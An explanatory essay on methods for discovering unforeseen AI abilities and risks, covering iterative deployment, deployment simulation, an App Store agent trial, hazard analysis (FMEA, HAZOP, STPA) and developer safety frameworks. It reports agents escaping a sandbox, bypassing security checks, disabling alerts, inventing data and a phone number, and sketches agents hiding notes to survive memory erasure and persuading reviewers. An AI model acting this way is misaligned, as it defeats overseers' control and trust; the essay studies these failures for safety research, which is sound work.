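OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's answers because earlier influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles. A pilot study then found that the limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts promoting misleading material might be the greater risk. It also found that academic safety benchmarks often didn't reflect what it saw in practice, so it built its own tests and classifiers. Some benchmarks measured only one narrow problem, such as gender bias about occupations, while others used multiple-choice questions or prompts unlike anything a customer would write.

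The surprises in real use were mostly about what people wanted from GPT-3. OpenAI knew that the model could write advertisements but had not thought to look for advertisements for fake medicine. Its monitoring therefore did not cover them, just as a set of benchmarks does not cover an ability that nobody has thought to test.

By 2025 OpenAI had turned the practice into a general principle. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* states that AI is improving gradually, so the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It attributes the company's caution over GPT-2 to an earlier belief that very powerful AI would arrive in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy lead who had worked on the GPT-2 release and co-written the 2022 lessons, disputed this account. Fortune (2025) reported his view that the GPT-2 launch "was 100% consistent" with iterative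 deployment and foreshadowed it. If he is right, a developer can hold a model back for nine months and still learn from its use, so the principle does not particularly favor fast releases.

### The failures of July 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the clearest example of use revealing something that tests had missed. The company had trained a model to work on its own for very long periods, and the model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI then allowed limited, monitored internal use.

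Earlier models generally gave up when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post its results only on an internal messaging system, but the public project it was working on had instructions to submit results to the project itself. After an hour, the model found a weakness in its sandbox, the software meant to isolate it, and published the results. In another case, it got past a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem.

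OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on these failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, since each step can look acceptable by itself. When OpenAI replayed some situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. It then restored limited access.

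OpenAI presents the episode as support for iterative deployment, and it is good evidence that the company's existing tests had a serious gap. However, the unauthorised publication happened during an internal evaluation, on a benchmark for training small language models quickly. Nobody had designed that evaluation to test whether the model would escape its sandbox, but it gave the model a long task with real obstacles, and somebody reviewed what the model did. A developer could set such tasks and review the model's behaviour without releasing it to customers.

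OpenAI still learns from models in use, but its later documents put more weight on evidence gathered before use. In the same month as the post, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before reinforcement learning continues on any leading model. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and required a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. The company had also decided to train its leading models without live internet access, and had held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

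### Turning use into evidence

Nobody can read a billion prompts a day, and users would object to having their conversations read. Clio, a system that Anthropic introduced in 2024, uses a language model to summarise conversations without personal details and groups similar summaries together. Analysts see descriptions of the groups instead of the conversations. The groups can reveal popular uses that nobody had listed beforehand.

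Clio is less suited to finding rare abilities. To protect privacy, it leaves out groups that come from too few users. Sampling is also a problem. If an ability appeared in 100 of a day's billion prompts and analysts ran such a system on a million of them, the sample would have only about a 10% chance of containing even one example, and one example would not be enough to form a group.

Companies also search their traffic for particular kinds of abuse. OpenAI uses moderation models for this, and OpenAI and Microsoft have jointly disclosed misuse by state actors. Such filters can find new users of a known method of abuse, but a person has to decide what the filters should look for.

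Another approach is to test a new model on old conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that most evaluations cover too little, are unrepresentative and look like tests. They take conversations that people had with an earlier OpenAI model, remove identifying details and replace the old model's reply with one from the unreleased model, to estimate how often the new model will misbehave. According to The Decoder, in trials with GPT-5 models the method was right 92% of the time about whether errors would become more or less common, and it also uncovered hidden misbehaviour.

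*OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) reports that deployment simulation can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. In a service with a billion daily messages, a behaviour just below that limit could occur almost 5,000 times a day. Statistical forecasts can extend to rarer behaviour, but only behaviour that somebody has specified.

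Old conversations are also less useful for finding new abilities, because people soon stop asking a chatbot for things it can't do. If the previous model could not work out where a photograph was taken, few users will have kept asking it to, so replaying their conversations will rarely test whether the new model can. The method should therefore be much better at predicting how often a model will misbehave in familiar situations than at revealing what people will try once they discover it can do more.

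OpenAI has a second language model imitate the responses of an agent's tools. *How we measure alignment*, a post by OpenAI, warns that inconsistencies in these imitations can reveal to the agent that the situation is artificial. The post also describes what OpenAI learns from monitoring its employees' use of models. After a user told it not to send messages on Slack, one agent disabled security alerts because it took the instruction to cover them. OpenAI publishes such cases for others to examine, so another developer can check whether its own agents make the same mistake.

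Incident reports like this one reveal kinds of failure that nobody had tested for, but only if a monitor or a person detects them. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour, that rare failures may take a long time to appear, and that its researchers' work may not resemble other people's. It also notes that when a safeguard blocks an action, the company cannot see what the model would have done next.

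In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations extensive access to its internal models and systems, partly to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. One of them, Transluce, will examine gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

Staged access limits how many people a new danger can affect before someone notices it, but it also makes rare abilities harder to notice. If 1,000 trusted users each send 20 prompts a day, an ability that shows up in one prompt in ten million will appear about once every 500 days. With a million users, it will appear about twice a day. A small trial can catch a common failure, such as the long-horizon model's tendency to work around restrictions, but a developer learns little about rare abilities from a few weeks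 without incidents among a few users.

### Open-world evaluations

Researchers can give an agent a difficult real task and watch closely, rather than wait for users to attempt one. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) proposes five criteria for such experiments. No single criterion is decisive, so the overall pattern is what matters. The table compares a typical benchmark with the paper's first trial, in which an agent had to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store.

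| Criterion | Typical benchmark | App Store trial |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | An isolated test environment | Apple's real forms, accounts and reviewers |
| Complexity and duration | Minutes or hours of human work | Many dependent steps over ten days, including the wait for Apple |
| Number of tasks | A large collection | One |
| Human intervention | None after the setup | Allowed for obstacles unrelated to the ability |
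| Method of evaluation | One overall score | Close reading of the agent's records |

Kapoor and colleagues chose this task because earlier studies had shown that agents could write code but had rarely examined the bureaucratic work of releasing software. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, a publicly available scaffold, and gave it a virtual Mac, an email account and the developer accounts it needed. They also told the model that it was being evaluated, reasoning that this knowledge might make it behave better but wouldn't by itself enable it to publish an app.

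After two rehearsals, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, complete Apple's forms and submit the app for review. Apple approved it ten days later. People had to intervene five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules or a crash in the scaffold. The other was avoidable and happened because the agent forgot where to find login details that the researchers had already given it.

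The trial cost about $1,000. Development and submission took $25, and nearly all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied. The researchers had set it to check every five minutes instead of the usual 30. Partway through the wait, the agent delegated the checks to simpler helper agents and shortened its notes, though nobody had told it to save money. This reduced the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

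An ordinary pass or fail score would have hidden this. It would also have hidden the more worrying fact that the agent made up a phone number when Apple's form asked for one, although it had earlier asked for help with missing login details. Kapoor and colleagues think their instructions may have contributed, because they had told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help. Apple approved the finished app even though it had a sound switch that did nothing and its store screenshots contained obvious formatting errors.

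The researchers told Apple about their results four weeks before publication because someone could use the same method to flood its store with apps. The setup took about eight hours of human work and $50, but a spammer would only have to do it once. Developing and submitting 1,000 apps at $25 each would then cost $25,000, not counting the cost of checking for replies.

The trial tested publishing an app, a task that someone had already thought of but benchmarks had neglected. It did not search for unknown categories of ability, and the unplanned discoveries came from reviewing what the agent did along the way. Other experiments in Kapoor and colleagues' survey produced similar surprises. Agents in one long-running project tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails, and customers of a small shop run by Claude talked it into giving away stock.

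Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. These experiments can't rank models, because different groups may get results that can't be compared, and chance differences between runs can be larger than the differences between models. The internet also changes, so an agent that repeats a task next year may find a description of how an earlier agent did it. When people help an agent, it can be hard to tell how much of the success is due to the agent. The records of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so reviewers can't be sure they have found everything noteworthy.

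A single success is also weak evidence of reliability. An agent with only a 5% chance of publishing the app would still succeed on its first try one time in 20, so one success can't rule out a 5% success rate with more than 95% confidence. At the same price per run, twenty repetitions would have cost about $20,000. But one success is enough to show a developer that a task is possible, provided the researchers record exactly how they helped.

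### When late discovery is acceptable

Defenders of iterative deployment argue that only real use tests general-purpose models broadly enough. Other methods have a weakness that supports this argument, since benchmark designers, examiner models and replayed conversations all draw on a narrower range of ideas than millions of users do. OpenAI does not assume that theory can predict every future problem, and it also argues that gradual release gives society time to adapt.

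An obvious objection to observing models in real use is that users find a dangerous ability only after they have access to it. Even a small trial can have effects that the developer can't reverse. OpenAI's long-horizon model publicly posted a technique for training small models faster. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already copied the technique, and six successive record-setting entries cited it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. This technique was harmless, but a dangerous one could have spread just as easily.

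A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but not one whose parameters, known as weights, it has published. OpenAI accepts that a decision to share weights should take into account how a malicious user could modify the model. Withholding the weights may only delay others from producing a similar model. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Leading models now cost far more to train, so replicating one probably takes longer.

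Critics also doubt that companies can judge fairly when a release is worth the risk. Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at a competing developer, list economic, scientific and prestige motives for deploying large models. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general alleged the company's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI has, however, delayed at least one model at some commercial cost. Although a financial motive doesn't make the argument for learning from use wrong, it gives outsiders a reason to ask what else the company could have tried first, such as a longer internal trial.

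How much late discovery matters depends on the ability. A rough estimate of the damage is

harm before a fix ≈ harmful uses per day × days until someone notices and acts × harm per use

If an ability appears 100 times a day, 1% of those uses are harmful, and the developer takes 30 days to notice and block it, there will be 30 harmful uses. If each one is a spam message, hardly anyone will care. If each is a fraud that costs its victim $5,000, the total loss is $150,000, which is serious, but victims could recover part of it through courts or insurance. If a single use could help start an epidemic, even one is too many.

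Learning from users is a reasonable policy for abilities like playing chess, writing in an odd style or publishing a mediocre app, because the harm is small and people who discover these abilities like to talk about them. Profiling strangers is a harder case. Each instance may do limited damage, but the person who benefits has no reason to report it and the victim may never find out, so it could go unnoticed for a long time.

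OpenAI now makes a similar distinction. *How we measure alignment* says that some failures may be "too consequential to risk appearing in deployment", and OpenAI searches for them with AI agents that vary a model's tasks and surroundings and adapt to its responses. These agents have found models using other people's login details and inventing records to replace lost data. They can run far more trials than a person could, without involving customers, but nobody can safely let them fully test the abilities that it would be worst to discover late.

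## Hazard analysis from safety engineering

Designers of airliners and chemical plants can't wait for customers to discover the worst faults either. They have developed methods for working out how a design could hurt people before anyone uses it. Safety engineers call this step hazard identification.

An AI evaluator usually starts with an ability, writes a test for it and then considers what harm a model that passes could do. Safety engineers often start with the harm and work back to the steps that lead to it, so they don't need a list of AI abilities to begin. Suppose the harm is a company paying a forged invoice. For that to happen, somebody or something has to find out who the company's suppliers are, write a convincing invoice and get an employee to approve it. The engineer then asks whether an AI model could do any of these things.

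Three of the best-known hazard analysis methods are failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) and systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). FMEA starts with the parts of a system, HAZOP with what the system is supposed to do, and STPA with the harm.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

In FMEA, analysts divide a system into parts and list the ways each part could fail. For each failure they record the likely causes, the effects on the rest of the system and how anyone would notice. In a common version, they then score the failure from 1 to 10 on three scales and multiply the scores:

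risk priority = severity × frequency × difficulty of detection

Suppose an AI office assistant reads and sends e-mail for an employee. If its address book supplied the wrong John Smith, the assistant could send a confidential contract to a stranger. Analysts might score this failure 8 for severity, 3 for frequency and 7 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to 168. If the address book failed to open, the scores might be 2, 5 and 1, which multiply to 10. The analysts would deal with the wrong contact first.

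Listing the parts that could break works well for an address book, because everyone knows what it should do and can recognise a failure. A language model has no such narrow function. If it turned out to be very good at talking employees into revealing their passwords, no part of it would have broken, so the list would not include this ability.

The scores also require data that hardly exist for new dangers. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) call their work a failure-mode analysis but decline to score how often failures occur or how easily people could detect them. They start from outcomes such as human extinction and ask what would have to go wrong at every stage, including the failure of attempts to intervene and recover. They warn that evidence for one stage does not establish the whole chain.

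### HAZOP and its guide words

HAZOP comes from the chemical industry. A team of people who design, run and maintain a plant divides it into sections and writes down what each section should do, such as carry 100 litres of coolant a minute to a reactor through a pipe. The team then combines this intention with a standard set of guide words. "Less" could mean that too little coolant flows, "reverse" that hot chemicals flow back up the pipe, and "as well as" that water has got into the coolant. For each realistic deviation, the team looks for causes, works out the consequences and checks whether existing safeguards are enough.

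We can apply the same words to the office assistant. Suppose its job is to e-mail meeting notes to everyone who attended.

| Guide word | Possible deviation | Ability the analyst might think to test |
|---|---|---|
| More | It writes to 10,000 people instead of ten | Writing a different, personally convincing message to each recipient |
| Part of | It sends only some of the notes | Changing readers' opinions by leaving things out |
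| As well as | It sends the notes along with something nobody asked for | Hiding information in ordinary text for another AI system to read |
| Other than | It uses the mailbox for something besides correspondence | Taking over accounts by requesting password-reset links |
| Reverse | The recipients direct the assistant | Following instructions that a stranger has put in an e-mail |
| Late | It waits before sending | Working out when a manager is too busy to read carefully |

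A test of how well the assistant summarises meetings would reveal none of these abilities. The number of questions is also limited. If the assistant had 12 jobs, each with five properties, seven guide words would produce 420 questions. A team could work through them in 35 hours at five minutes each, but nobody could test every combination of a thousand skills.

However, the guide word is only "other than", so the analyst has to think of password resets unaided. One who knows that websites send reset links by e-mail may do so, while another might write only "sends the wrong file". HAZOP ensures that somebody considers each kind of deviation, but the quality of the answers depends on the team.

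### STPA

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, explains that engineers use STPA, a four-stage method of hazard analysis, in aviation, car-making, rail and defence to fill gaps left by methods such as FMEA and HAZOP. Accidents can happen when every part works as designed but the parts interact badly, and analysts who examine each part separately may miss these interactions.

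Analysts first list losses, which are outcomes the people concerned consider unacceptable, and hazards, which are system states that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions. For the office assistant, a loss might be the exposure of customers' medical records, and a hazard might be that the assistant sends records outside the company. Analysts then reverse the hazard to get a safety constraint, which is that the assistant must not send records outside the company.

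In the second stage, analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands each part of the system and what feedback comes back. Controllers can be people, teams, programs or AI agents. In this case, an administrator decides which files the assistant can open, and an employee approves its messages.

In the third stage, analysts check every command in the diagram for four ways it could be unsafe. Here is how they might check the employee's approval.

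| Problem with the command | Example of an unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The employee doesn't approve an urgent warning to customers |
| Somebody gives it when it does harm | The employee approves a message with medical records attached |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The employee approves the message before the assistant adds the attachment |
| It lasts too long or not long enough | An approval meant for one message stays in force for a week |

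Finally, analysts work out why each unsafe action might occur. Perhaps the employee approves the medical records because the assistant displays only a summary of each message, and the summary leaves out the attachment. Evaluators now have a reason to test whether the assistant writes misleading summaries, an ability nobody had listed when the analysis started.

### What the trials on AI show

Mylius applied STPA to a hypothetical AI agent doing research inside an AI company, where the loss was the theft of the company's intellectual property. The analysis produced several unsafe control actions for each command, and Mylius traced the causes of four of them:

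- Staff notice an attempted leak but delay shutting the agent down, because managers want to finish an important project and the security team lacks the authority to overrule them.
- A command to erase the agent's memory fails because of a bug, and nothing checks whether it worked.
- The agent persuades a human reviewer to approve suspicious work.
- The agent makes small changes to ordinary files, leaving itself notes that survive the erasure of its memory.

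The first two have little to do with the model's abilities, so even a perfect set of ability tests would have missed them. The last two point to abilities evaluators could test, namely persuading a reviewer and storing information where nobody expects it.

Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. This is plausible, but the study is weak evidence for it. No second team analysed the same agent without STPA. Mylius instead compared the results with an existing sketch of a safety argument for the same scenario, which was never meant to be exhaustive. The hazards came from an existing threat model, so the analysis added causes of known dangers but did not test whether STPA can find new dangers. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might have reached similar results.

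Rismani and colleagues (2024), whom Mylius cites, used case studies to show how unsafe control actions could lead to losses in narrow AI systems, which do one particular job. Mylius also describes a reliability trial on Google's services. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and Google estimated that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That estimate is a judgement about what would have happened, and the engineers had the advantage of knowing what the services were supposed to do.

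### Dark speculation

Engineers who use STPA still have to think of the possible losses themselves. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to imagine disasters and estimate how much each one matters. One group writes detailed stories of catastrophes that have never happened. Insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of the catastrophe in each story. Decision-makers combine the results, and the cycle starts again.

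The proposal builds on an American programme for terrorism insurance. In 2024 the programme had insurers estimate their losses if a car bomb containing radioactive caesium exploded at a specific street corner in Atlanta. It specified the amount of explosive, the direction of the wind and the neighbourhoods that the cloud would reach. Insurers could estimate their losses even though no such attack had happened, because they know which buildings and workers they cover in those neighbourhoods.

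Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have only imagined and those that nobody has imagined. If r is the number of catastrophes of one type per year and m is their average cost, then

average yearly loss = r₁m₁ + r₂m₂ + r₃m₃

where the three terms stand for observed, imagined and unimagined catastrophes. Here is an invented example.

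| Type of catastrophe | Frequency | Average cost | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | Once a year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Imagined | Once in 100 years | $5 billion | $50 million |
| Unimagined | Once in 500 years | $50 billion | $100 million |

The true total is $160 million a year. An analyst who relied only on history would estimate $10 million, and one who added the imagined catastrophes would estimate $60 million. Carpenter and colleagues likewise claim that, under reasonable assumptions, their process gives better estimates than history alone. Each new story also moves a catastrophe from the last row to the one above, where people can prepare for it.

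The improvement depends on how well the underwriters judge probabilities, though. If they thought the imagined catastrophes were five times as likely as they are, the estimate would be $260 million, which is still closer to the truth than $10 million. If they overestimated by a factor of ten, the estimate would be $510 million, and the analyst would have done better to ignore the stories. In the Atlanta example, the insurers had to estimate only the losses from an attack, not its probability. For an AI disaster, underwriters would have to estimate the probability without any record of similar events.

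Detailed stories can also mislead, because each added detail makes a story less likely to happen exactly as written but often makes it more believable. Underwriters therefore need to estimate the probability of the general kind of event that a story describes. Carpenter and colleagues recommend that the writers and underwriters work independently, which should help because people who have just invented a disaster may overestimate its chances. They also expect careful estimates to calm exaggerated fears as well as correct complacency.

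The stories may be more useful to evaluators than the probabilities. A story about an AI-assisted disaster has to describe what the AI does, so evaluators can test whether a current model can do it. But the analyst cannot use this process to estimate the last row of the table, and would arrive at the same $60 million whether the unimagined catastrophes cost $100 million a year or nothing.

### What developers promise

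Most leading AI developers have published safety frameworks, which describe how they will identify and manage severe risks. Mylius notes that some mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but that none describes a systematic method for finding hazards.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe a model for dangers without a fixed list. To score well, a developer had to commit to open-ended red teaming before release, say what time, resources and access the testers would have, and explain why the testers had the right expertise. The researchers gave 0% if a framework did not mention the subject, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for limited information,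 and so on up to 100%. Red teaming by the developer's own staff counted for 70% of the result and red teaming by outsiders for 30%.

| Developer | Own staff | Outsiders | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| G42 | 10% | 0% | 7% |
| NVIDIA | 10% | 0% | 7% |
| Anthropic, Cohere, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even the highest score was for only a hint that red teaming might reveal new risks. The developers scored somewhat better for their plans to look for new risks after release. Meta scored 63% for planning regular threat-modelling exercises and adding new kinds of risk to its assessments. G42 and Cohere each scored 25%, and no other developer scored above 10%.

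One researcher gave the initial scores for red teaming, and two others reviewed them. The boundary between 10% and 25% is a matter of judgement, but different judges would probably not have given good scores. Stelling and colleagues disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, had helped G42 write its framework.

Stelling and colleagues assessed only what developers promise in their frameworks, so a developer that scored zero may still look for unknown risks. Anthropic had published research on open-ended red teaming in 2022 but received no credit for it, because nobody outside the company could tell whether the work had continued. OpenAI also scored zero, although it later gave outside organisations access to its systems, partly to find failures it had not anticipated. In an earlier version of its framework, OpenAI had promised a dedicated effort to identify new categories of risk and admitted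 that its list of categories was almost certainly incomplete. Some frameworks have changed since the assessment, and Anthropic replaced its own in February 2026.

Such a promise would still be valuable, because developers can quietly drop work they never committed to. Published safety benchmarks can't replace it, because most of those Yu and colleagues audited test only for documented risks.

### What the EU's code requires

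The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to providers of the most advanced models and covers systemic risks, roughly those that could cause serious harm on a large scale. According to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories commit to following "a structured process to identify the systemic risks stemming from the model" and to developing scenarios for each risk they identify. These commitments do not prescribe a method such as HAZOP or STPA.

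According to CSET, developers must always assess four risks under the code and are also expected to identify others. The four are loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to carry out the full process at least before they put a model on the market. They must also run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, which can depend on time, computing power, user access or what a model can connect to. Under the code's precautionary principle, developers should consider current trends in research and adoption when they identify risks. They must also estimate when their models will reach the next level of a risk, but only if they have already defined levels for that risk.

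This goes further than most of the frameworks did, because it commits developers to searching for other risks. But every later step applies only to the risks a developer has identified. According to CSET, developers repeat the process until every identified risk is acceptable. A developer that overlooked a risk could therefore complete every step correctly and still release a dangerous model.

The experts who led the drafting of the chapter saw a similar weakness in the regulator, the EU's AI Office. They warned that nobody there had the job of following developments in frontier AI, and they recommended a foresight unit to do it.

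### Whether these methods could reveal an unknown ability

Engineers developed these methods for machines whose design and purpose they understood. Critics can fairly object that nobody fully understands how a large language model works, and that its purpose depends on the user. But analysts can treat the model as a sealed box and concentrate on its connections to the outside world. If an office assistant can affect the world only by e-mail, it can do harm only by e-mail, however many unknown abilities it has. A program that blocks unapproved messages to outside addresses would stop frauds that nobody has thought of, as well as familiar ones. The main safety advantage of hazard analysis may be that a constraint can protect people from an ability that no one has discovered.

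The protection weakens as the number of connections grows. An assistant that can also browse the web and run programs could affect so many other systems that no diagram could include them all. A company that publishes its model's parameters can't draw the diagram at all, because it doesn't know what other people will connect the model to. Analysts also have to revise their work whenever someone adds a tool. Mylius argues that a control diagram makes the revision easier, because it shows which commands the change affects.

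The methods also depend on what their users can imagine and already believe. Subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's traits from apparently unrelated text, is a good test case. Suppose a HAZOP team in 2024 had reviewed a plan to train a student model to follow instructions using a teacher model's answers. The guide words "as well as" would have led the team to ask, rightly, what else the student might learn. But the team would probably have thought of factual errors and offensive language, noted that a filter removes them, and moved on.

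A team with more varied experience might do better. Mylius suggests that language models could do parts of the analysis, because STPA divides it into small, clearly defined tasks. That would save a lot of time, but models that share training data may miss the same hazards.

The most important gap is the lack of evidence that STPA can predict an ability that people later observe in a model. Mylius did not test this, and recommends that developers start with a small trial. One scenario in Mylius's September 2025 analysis does resemble a later event. In the scenario, an agent uses ordinary files to keep information it should have lost. In 2026 METR reported that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had coordinated during a test. In both cases an agent gets round a barrier to information, but an agent that leaves notes for itself is quite different from hundreds of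 agents working together. The threat model that Mylius started from also included hidden messages in innocent-looking outputs, so the resemblance can't be credited entirely to STPA.

Researchers could run a fairer test with past incidents. OpenAI's long-horizon model, for example, escaped its sandbox and published its results without permission. Researchers could describe the model and sandbox as they were before the incident to two teams who had not heard of it. One team would use STPA and the other would hold an ordinary workshop. The researchers would then check whether each team foresaw the escape and how many other dangers it listed, since a correct warning is of little use in a list of 2,000.
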